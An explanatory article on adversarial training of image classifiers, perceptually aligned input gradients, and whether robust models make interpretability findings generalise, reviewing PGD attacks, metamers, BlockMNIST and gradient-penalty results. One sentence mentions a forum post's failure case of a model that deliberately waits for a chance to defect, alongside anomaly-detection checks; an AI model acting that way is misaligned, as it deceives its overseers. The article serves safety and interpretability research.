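# Adversarial training, perceptually aligned gradients and the legibility of neural network mechanisms

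## What are adversarial training, input gradients and arguments from mechanism?

Adversarial training is a method of training neural networks so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not alter the network's answer. Researchers developed it in the 2010s, mainly for image classifiers (programs that assign a label such as "panda" or "truck" to a picture), as a defence against inputs designed to fool them. As a side effect, a map of the pixels that most affect an adversarially trained classifier tends to show the edges and shapes of the object, while the same map for an ordinary classifier looks like static. Some AI safety researchers have therefore asked whether adversarial training could make the inner workings of neural networks easier to understand, and whether that understanding would be a sounder basis for predicting what a network does on inputs nobody has tried.

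### Adversarial examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct label. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over a set of labelled examples, and the result is called a standard model.

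An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, by an amount meant to preserve its true label, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs. They changed the pixel values up or down by 0.007 on the network's own scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the two photographs look the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3%, as shown in the images reproduced in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

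Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is mostly arithmetic. If a model computes a score as a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, then changing every value by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by ε × m × n. A colour image 224 pixels on a side has about 150,000 pixel values, so with ε at 0.007 the score rises by roughly 1,000m, though no pixel changes visibly. Random noise of the same size does much less because its effects mostly cancel. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the worst-case change (with ε at 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1) raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

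For small changes to the input, many deep networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same trick to work. The trick requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel's value increased. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel by ε in that direction.

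An attack of this kind has a perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm, which measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that moving every pixel by the full ε suits the ℓ∞ norm because that norm doesn't limit how many pixels change. The images within the budget form what is called a "ball" around the original, although for ℓ∞ its shape is a box.

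Choosing a budget means assuming that every image inside the ball should have the same label as the original. This assumption fails if the budget is too large. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker may change each by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training trains a model on the worst perturbation an attack can find within the budget around each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

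$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input with correct label y, 𝒟 for the distribution the examples come from, δ for a perturbation, 𝒮 for the set of perturbations within the budget, and L for the loss. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the δ in 𝒮 that raises the loss most, and in the outer problem, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss under that δ low, on average over the data.

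Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss here. Under the ℓ∞ norm, PGD processes each training image as follows.

1. Start at a random point inside the ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
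3. Project back: wherever a pixel now differs from its original value by more than ε, reset it to the nearest allowed value. Pixels must also stay within the range that an image can hold.
4. Repeat the step and the projection a set number of times.
5. Give the network the resulting image with the original's correct label, and update the weights to lower the loss there.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, one round of steps 2 and 3 is

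$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and took seven steps of 2. Seven such steps could move a value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. This procedure required seven gradient computations before every weight update.

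There is no proof that PGD finds the worst case, but there is some experimental evidence. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. Training on a weaker attack can fail badly. When they trained networks on the one-step fast gradient sign method with a large budget, the networks learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD. There is also no proof that the weight update in step 5 lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, but neither condition holds for these networks. In practice, the loss still fell steadily.

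A robust model is one trained to withstand perturbations within a budget, though it can still fail often. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unchanged inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy when someone attacks each input within the budget. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A robust accuracy means little without the norm, the budget and the attack used, and it is only an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. The method did far better on handwritten digits, with 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under the strongest attack the team tried. A one-step attack cut a standard network's accuracy on the same task from 99.2% to 6.4%.

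### The input gradient as a picture

One can also look at the gradient used in the attack. An input gradient is the direction in input space in which a model's score or loss rises fastest. It has one entry for each pixel value, so it has the same shape as the image. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out weight updates during training, finds it with little computation.

To display the input gradient as an ordinary colour image, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, clipped its entries to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. For handwritten digits, they showed positive entries in blue and negative ones in red. The lack of any further processing matters because researchers had already produced readable pictures from standard networks with more elaborate techniques, which make it hard to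 know how much of the legibility comes from the technique.

Perceptually aligned gradients are input gradients that look to people like meaningful changes to the image. Accuracy alone does not produce them. In the linear classifier for 3s and 7s, the gradient is proportional to the weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that a picture of the weights' signs does not look related to 3s and 7s, although the classifier was right more than 98% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust models do follow features such as edges. Looking meaningful to people is an imprecise criterion, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, cautioned that the claims of human alignment rested mostly on visualisations and still needed a rigorous definition. A gradient also describes only how the model responds to very small changes at one image, so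 it leaves much of how the model works unexplained.

### Features, superposition, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations relate to its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to work from the 1980s on how networks spread concepts across many units. Its basic data are activations, the numbers that a network's intermediate units, or neurons, produce as the network processes an input.

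The word **feature** has two meanings. In work on robustness, a feature is a pattern in the data that predicts the label. A robust feature still predicts the label after a permitted perturbation, while a non-robust feature predicts it only on unchanged inputs. A spurious feature is a pattern, such as a background, that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A spurious feature can be robust, because a tiny change to the pixels does not turn a meadow into a beach. In interpretability, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) said they had no definition they were confident of. They used "a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to" as a working definition, and treated each feature as a direction in activation space.

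**Superposition** occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap, so one active feature makes each of its neighbours look about 31% active, which causes errors unless the network filters it out. Superposition is one explanation of why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

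A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. If h is the list of activations, the SAE approximates h as Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and z is a long list of numbers, nearly all zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few non-zero entries in z. Researchers hope that each direction means one thing. Barez and colleagues report in their survey that by mid-2024 SAEs worked on models with billions of parameters, but they also list known failures, including features that never activate and dictionaries that change with the random seed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that supervised methods often beat SAEs when a researcher already has labelled examples of a concept.

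**Circuits.** A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for some behaviour, and its faithfulness is the share of that behaviour that the subset reproduces alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, stresses that a circuit is a causal claim. Researchers test the claim by intervening on the model, for instance by deleting a component or replacing its activations with those from a different input, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) notes that circuits built from polysemantic components are dense and hard to read, which is a large part of why people build them from SAE features.

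### The argument from mechanism

No finite set of tests covers every input a model will receive. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that knowledge of a model's internals could show how it will behave in untested situations. An argument from mechanism is an argument that a model will behave well on untested inputs because of how it computes its answers on tested ones. In its simplest form, the argument is that the model gets the tested inputs right by following a certain procedure, that this procedure is a correct way of doing the task, and that the model will therefore get the untested inputs right too.

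Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one of their five tasks, a language model judges whether a price lies between two bounds. Earlier work had found that the model in effect compares the price with each bound and combines the results. Huang and colleagues copied the internal values that carry this procedure from a run on a new input into runs on familiar inputs, and checked whether the output changed accordingly. If it did, they predicted that the model's answer to the new input was correct. Some of the new inputs were unusual, such as prices with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. Across the tasks, this method raised the average AUC-ROC, which measures how well right answers are told from wrong ones, by 13.84% over earlier methods.

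This supports a modest version of the idea that mechanism predicts behaviour, since the method needs the new input before it can check whether the familiar procedure is running. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a similar check, which finds the normal reason for a model's behaviour on training data and then tests whether that reason still applies to each new input. Vouching for a model in advance, on inputs nobody has seen, requires more than such a check, and interpretability researchers seldom attempt it, according to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025).

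Adversarial examples show what can go wrong. GoogLeNet applied the same weights in the same order to both panda photographs, but labelled one "panda" and the other "gibbon". Someone who had studied how the network recognises pandas, and then looked at the second photograph, would have had every reason to expect "panda".

One might reply that "mechanism" should mean only the circuit that recognizes ordinary pandas, not the whole calculation. Perhaps a different part of the network handles the altered photograph. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* provides evidence for this. Its method changes a model's parameters slightly and measures how the loss on each input changes. Losses change together on inputs that the model handles in the same way, and adversarial examples are among the inputs whose losses change differently from those on trusted inputs.

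But the reply preserves only the claim that the good procedure yields good answers, without any assurance about which inputs will trigger that procedure. People sort images by how they look, while the network evidently also uses something else. A description such as "this unit detects ears" may omit that other factor, even if it was accurate on every photograph anyone checked. This is why robust models are of interest. If images that look alike to a person were also processed alike inside the network, findings from tested inputs would be more likely to hold for untested ones, at least within the perturbation budget.

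### Where the proposal came from

The observation is nearly as old as adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that the weights of their adversarially trained network had become "significantly more localized and interpretable", and Tsipras and colleagues suggested in 2018 that robust training could make models easier to understand. The idea also came up in an AI safety forum discussion. The post *some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* sorted the reasons by the kind of failure that training might fix, from a classifier that relies on high-frequency noise to a model that deliberately waits for a chance to defect. A commenter added interpretability as another reason, because adversarial training weeds out some non-robust features and those that remain tend to be clearer. The commenter's examples all came from vision, and the commenter wondered about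 language models.

Stephen Casper argued in a series of forum posts that adversarial training is a good way to make the internals of networks more interpretable. Casper also concluded that standard networks use predictive patterns that people may never be able to explain intuitively, however hard they study them. Bereska's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) set out a research plan based on the connection between interpretability and robustness, while conceding that the reasons for it "remain poorly understood". Bereska proposed to test whether superposition correlates with vulnerability across architectures, and to train standard and robust models on the same tasks and compare their circuits.

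## What do the gradients of adversarially trained models look like?

Taking many steps along the input gradient of an adversarially trained image classifier can turn a photograph of one animal into a passable picture of another. Researchers established this between 2018 and 2020, mostly by looking at the images. Later experiments measured the effect and confirmed a large difference between robust and standard models, though even the robust models fall well short of matching human perception.

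### Pictures of the gradient

Tsipras and colleagues plotted gradients for MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that merges similar classes into a few broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". For each dataset, they compared a standard network with networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. In all three, the standard network's gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks showed recognisable edges. The team judged this by eye and called the experiments "only exploratory".

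Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD from test images with a budget far larger than the one used in training. On Restricted ImageNet, the ℓ2 training budget was 1 and the new budget was 40. Spread evenly over an image's 150,000 pixel values, the first changes each value by less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale, and the second by about 26 steps. The resulting images looked like the originals with noise added when the network was standard, but often looked like members of another class when it was robust. With the robust network, blends of the original and the result also looked like plausible intermediate images.

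A change of that size can alter what the picture shows, so nobody could train a network to ignore it. The behaviour therefore extends well beyond what the network was directly trained to do. It also counts against the suspicion that robust models resist attacks only because their gradients are useless to an attacker.

### Making images with a classifier

If climbing a class's score adds the features of that class, a classifier can serve as an image generator. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, tried this with ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, training one robust network for each dataset. To make an image of class y, they fitted a normal distribution to the training images of that class, drew a blurry random seed x₀ from it, and used PGD to find

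$$x = \underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L(x', y)$$

On ImageNet, ε was 40 and PGD took 60 steps. The method used no second network and no added preference for smooth or natural-looking images, which earlier attempts with standard classifiers had needed. With small changes to the objective, it also filled in missing patches, sharpened low-resolution photographs and turned sketches of animals into realistic pictures. Most of the examples in the paper were drawn at random rather than picked for quality.

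Santurkar and colleagues also reported Inception Scores, which are high when a separate classifier labels the generated images confidently and the labels vary across images. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading purpose-built generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. On CIFAR-10, they scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22.

The team warned that the ImageNet score may overstate the quality of their images. The images are in effect adversarial examples, optimised to make one classifier confident, and such examples often fool other classifiers, including the one that computes the score. The images did much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower.

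The images show that a robust classifier's score rises when recognisable features of the class appear, but the classifier can still be inaccurate or rely on spurious features. The network behind the ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate. When Santurkar and colleagues trained an ℓ∞-robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, its gradient was legible, but the classifier seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and their attempts to turn zebras into horses failed.

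### Turning representations back into images

Largely the same team then looked one layer inside the network. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the activations of the last layer but one, which the final layer combines into class scores. Call this list of numbers R(x). They took a source image x₁ and an unrelated target image x₂, and changed the source until its representation matched the target's:

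$$x_1' = x_1 + \underset{\delta}{\arg\min}\; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

With a standard ResNet-50, the altered image still looked like the source, although the network represented it almost exactly as it represented the target. The altered image looked like the target when the ResNet-50 was robust. The robust network gave this result from different starting images and from pure noise, including for targets from classes absent from the training data.

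In one part of this experiment, which didn't rely on visual judgment, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the source could move and measured how close its representation came to the target's. A small movement was enough for a close match in the standard network, but the robust network required a movement much larger than the training budget. Resistance to changes within the budget therefore can't be the whole explanation.

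The test concerns what information reaches a late layer. In the standard network, two pictures that look nothing alike can produce nearly the same list of numbers there, and such pairs are much harder to construct for the robust network. The test does not show how the earlier layers compute those numbers or what any single number means. Engstrom and colleagues did find that raising one coordinate at a time produced recognisable patterns, but claims about what individual units represent need their own tests with people.

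### Robustness without adversarial training

All of these networks came from adversarial training, so the effect might have been a quirk of that procedure. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, checked this with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging. Given a network f, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times and averages the outputs:

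$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,f(x+u)\,]$$

Here u is noise drawn independently for every pixel value, and σ sets its strength. If two images are close together, their clouds of noisy copies mostly overlap, so the averages cannot differ much. This yields a guarantee. If p₁ and p₂ are the highest and second-highest average scores at x, the predicted class stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

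$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ at 0.5 and average scores of 0.8 and 0.1, for example, r is about 0.53. The guarantee covers all attacks, including ones that nobody has invented, whereas robust accuracy under PGD covers only PGD. In practice one has to estimate the averages from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

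Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had been trained on noisy images but not on adversarial examples. They then used gradient steps to raise the score of a target class, averaging each gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. The results resembled the target classes, as they had for adversarially trained networks, but often lacked overall coherence. One synthesised solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. PGD tended to produce a single object when the noise level σ was 1, but scattered fragments across the image when σ was 0.25.

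The alignment therefore probably comes from robustness in general, or from something both methods share. The evidence is again visual, and the team maximised the raw class score instead of lowering the usual loss partly because this produced better-looking pictures.

### How much robustness does it take?

In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, using four ℓ∞ budgets, and attacked each network with ten steps of PGD.

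| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at 4/255 | Accuracy under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The gradients looked aligned at every budget, and large perturbations of these networks' inputs also turned images of cats into dogs and frogs into deer. Training at the smallest budget, 1/255, did not reduce clean accuracy, and the resulting network withstood very few attacks at 8/255. It did withstand about a third of the attacks at 4/255, while the standard network withstood almost none. A network can therefore have aligned gradients with little robustness at the usual budget, though every network here that had them was at least somewhat robust.

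Aggarwal and colleagues also tested networks' heat maps on photographs of birds. They drew a box around the region that a heat map marked as important, and counted a success when this box overlapped enough with a human-drawn box around the bird. A standard ResNet-50 succeeded on 60.4% of images, compared with 77.9% for a network trained with a budget of 0.5 and 69.9% for one trained with a budget of 2. The heat maps came from a technique that uses internal activations, so this is indirect evidence about gradients, but it also favours a small budget.

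Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) measured perceptual alignment more directly in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They compared classifiers' gradients with the direction in which an image becomes more probable, which they estimated using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. They scored how similar the two look using LPIPS, a similarity measure that tracks human judgements well. On CIFAR-10, they trained networks with adversarial training, with noise and with a penalty on large gradients, each at many strengths. For all three methods, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. Accuracy also fell when the training became too strong. They acknowledge that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier they would have liked to use.

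### Can people recognise what the model treats as the same?

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked people outside the research team what they saw, which none of the experiments above did. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to a person. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image at some stage of a network. To make one, the team started from white noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until the activations matched. Because later stages depend only on earlier ones, their activations matched too, as did the network's answer.

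This resembles the inversion experiment of Engstrom and colleagues, but the team applied it at many stages of each network and then asked about 20 people per experiment to assign each image to one of 16 categories. If a network discards only information that people also discard, people should recognise the metamers. For ten standard vision networks, recognition fell steadily through the stages to close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise.

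Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable in every vision network tested, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Favouring smooth images when generating a standard network's metamers helped somewhat, but less than adversarial training, so removing fine-grained noise cannot explain all of the benefit. Results were broadly similar for networks that recognise spoken words. People still often failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of robust networks. The scores also overstate how recognisable the pictures were, because people chose among only 16 image categories and could guess correctly from a badly distorted picture.

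More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability were correlated (ρ = 0.73), but mostly because the adversarially trained networks as a group differed from the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (ρ = 0.31). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. One blurred its internal maps before shrinking them, and the other began with filters modelled on the primate visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the blurring network's metamers much more often. Adversarial training helps in a way that the usual measures of robustness do not fully capture.

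Other networks also generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard network, but did better on those of robust networks. The team inferred that standard networks ignore differences between inputs in idiosyncratic ways, and that adversarial training removes some of these idiosyncrasies.

Metamers show what information a stage of the network discards, but much less about how it uses the rest. As Feather and colleagues point out, a network that only copied its input from stage to stage would pass the test perfectly without being able to recognise anything.

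### Planted distractors

A gradient can look meaningful without highlighting the pixels that determine the answer. Testing for this requires images in which those pixels are known in advance. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces such a dataset, called BlockMNIST. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square patch crossed by lines, which is the same for both labels.

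Standard and robust networks both classified these images with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the patch almost never changed a prediction. The standard networks' gradients still highlighted both the digit and the patch, while the ℓ2-robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard networks' gradients marked every place where a digit might appear in some image, and they called this feature leakage. When they fixed the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' gradients marked only the digit, as predicted. They also proved that, on a simplified dataset, an infinitely wide standard network with one hidden layer can have gradients of equal size on every block that could hold the signal and zero on blocks that never do. In a small experiment, each input had ten numbers, and one of the first five held the signal. A standard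 network weighted all five equally, while an adversarially trained network picked out the number that held the signal.

The standard gradient correctly shows that changing the patch would affect the score, but it will mislead a person who takes it to show what determined this particular answer.

Nobody knows which pixels are decisive in a real photograph, so Shah and colleagues used an indirect test. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, then trained one new network on only the top fraction and another on only an equal bottom fraction. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the network trained on the top fraction should be more accurate. With gradients from standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was less accurate whenever they kept less than 40% of the pixels. With gradients from robust networks, it was generally more accurate, and the gap widened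 as the perturbation budget used in adversarial training grew. Because the accuracies come from newly trained networks, the test shows where the information in an image lies, but gives only indirect evidence of which information the original network used.

BlockMNIST avoids that problem, but its task is easy because the distractor is unrelated to the label. In the horse and zebra photographs, the blue sky apparently was related to the label, and a robust network relied on it. A gradient that points to the digit also doesn't show how the network distinguishes a 0 from a 1.

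### Larger models and vision-language models

Recent work often assumes that gradients are aligned and builds on this. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to measure distances between images, so that the edits it proposes for changing a classifier's answer follow directions meaningful to people. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) steers a diffusion model with a classifier's gradients and reports better images when the classifier is robust.

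*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier for similar guidance, and cites as a reason Srinivas and Fleuret's result that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, suppose we add the same number to every class's score, and that number depends on the image. This changes the gradient of each score but not the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. Two networks that assign identical probabilities can therefore produce different gradient images, at least when the images show the gradient of a score and not of the loss.

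CLIP is a widely used vision-language model trained to match images with their captions. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares how well the representations of ordinary and adversarially trained versions of its image encoder predict which images people find similar. With one encoder design, the ordinary version scored 87.2% and the adversarially trained version 90.6%. When an attacker perturbed the images, the ordinary version's score fell to zero, while the adversarially trained version scored 74.3% under one kind of attack and 66.1% under another. Fine-tuning the ordinary encoder for the task improved its score on unperturbed images more than adversarial training did, to 95.4%, but it still scored zero under attack.

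## Why does robustness bring gradients into line with human perception?

Adversarial training in effect penalises large input gradients. The network must still respond to differences between real images, so the gradient that remains mostly corresponds to realistic changes to an image. This is the best-supported explanation of perceptually aligned gradients, though nobody has proved it for deep networks. Other explanations are based on a resemblance between the gradient and the image, or on the shape of the boundary between classes. Researchers have also tested whether aligned gradients make networks robust, by training networks to have such gradients and then attacking them.

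### Adversarial training as a penalty on the gradient

For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla L(x)$$

Of all the perturbations with an ℓ2 size of at most ε, the one that raises this most points along the gradient. The worst-case loss is therefore about

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_2$$

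So training on the worst case is roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the length of the gradient, and ε sets its strength. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst perturbation is the one the fast gradient sign method uses, and the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested how much of adversarial training this approximation captures. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, on ImageNet with the ℓ∞ version of the penalty and no adversarial examples. They attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, some of which use the model's outputs but not its gradients. With a budget of 4/255, the penalised network's robust accuracy was 51.6%, compared with 56.1% for an adversarially trained network and zero for a standard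 one. Its clean accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 77.2% for the adversarially trained network and 84.2% for the standard one.

The penalised network trailed the adversarially trained one by 0.4 percentage points at a budget of 1/255, 1.2 points at 2/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255. A linear approximation should get worse in this way as the perturbation grows. But the gaps at the two smaller budgets may understate the penalty's disadvantage, because the adversarially trained network was trained only for 4/255.

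Earlier attempts to get robustness by penalising the gradient had mostly disappointed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the trouble to ReLU, a common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, which makes the penalty hard to minimise. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached a robust accuracy of only 6.8% with ReLU, but 30.0% with a smooth substitute, close to the 32.6% that the same network reached with adversarial training.

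Penalising only the size of the Swin Transformer's gradients also made them look like the input images. The correlation across pixels between the size of the gradient and how sharply the image changes was −0.45 for the standard network, whose gradients were largest in flat regions, and +0.56 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained networks.

### Why a small gradient need not be a meaningful one

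The derivation does not imply that gradients should align with human perception. Dividing all of a network's class scores by 100 makes each score's gradient 100 times smaller, but the gradient looks the same once rescaled for display. The network gives the same answers, and an attacker needs the same perturbation to change them. The penalty also treats all directions alike, so a unit of gradient that appears as static adds as much to it as a unit that outlines a dog's ear.

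The classification loss must therefore be partly responsible for the alignment. Dividing the scores by 100 makes the network far less confident, which raises the loss on images that it classifies correctly. Training has to compromise between keeping gradients small and lowering the loss, so it concentrates the limited gradient in the directions that lower the loss most. The explanations below differ over which directions those are.

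None of these explanations can fully account for the gradients of individual class scores. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that a robust classifier's gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the attack used in training depends on them. This is right for the gradient of the loss. But adding the same image-dependent number to every class's score, as described earlier, leaves the loss unchanged, so it doesn't affect an attack on the loss. Adversarial training therefore does not force the gradient of an individual score to be meaningful. These gradients usually look meaningful anyway, which must be partly due to the network's design or to how training proceeds.

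### Resemblance between the gradient and the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started with the simplest possible classifier. It has a fixed list of weights z, computes the score ⟨x, z⟩ (the sum of each pixel value times its weight), and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The gradient of this score is z. To change the answer with the smallest perturbation, an attacker should move straight along z until the score reaches zero. The distance to the decision boundary, where the answer changes, is therefore

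$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. The team called the middle expression the alignment between image and gradient, so for this classifier robustness and alignment are the same number.

For example, take an image with two pixels, x = (3, 4). If the weights are (1, 0), the boundary is 3 units away. If they are (0.6, 0.8), which point in the same direction as the image, the boundary is 5 units away, and no other weights can put it farther away.

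A deep ReLU network is more complicated, but near any given image it usually behaves like a linear function plus a constant. Let g be the gradient of the gap between the top class's score and that of its nearest rival, and let β be the part of the gap that comes from the network's bias terms, the constants added at each layer. The distance to the boundary, as estimated from the network's behaviour at x, then satisfies

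$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}$$

In a network with no bias terms, β is zero and the two sides are equal. Otherwise alignment and robustness can come apart.

Alignment and robustness did not always rise together in experiments. Etmann and colleagues trained networks with gradient penalties of many strengths, 16 of them on MNIST and others on ImageNet. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose and then levelled off as the constant term grew. Across individual images, alignment and robustness were closely correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. In the ImageNet network they examined, ⟨x, g⟩ was positive about as often as it was negative, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. Alignment ignores the sign, and it rose because the values spread further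 from zero.

So the linear case is at best a partial guide to photographs. A linear classifier also has the same gradient for every image, and that one gradient can't resemble all of them.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, close that gap for networks flexible enough to change their loss on each training example independently of the others. They prove that, under a cap on the combined size of the class gradients and constant terms at each training image, the loss is lowest when every class's gradient at an image is a multiple of that image. They also prove that such a classifier is as robust as possible at its training images, among classifiers whose constant terms are not too large relative to their gradients.

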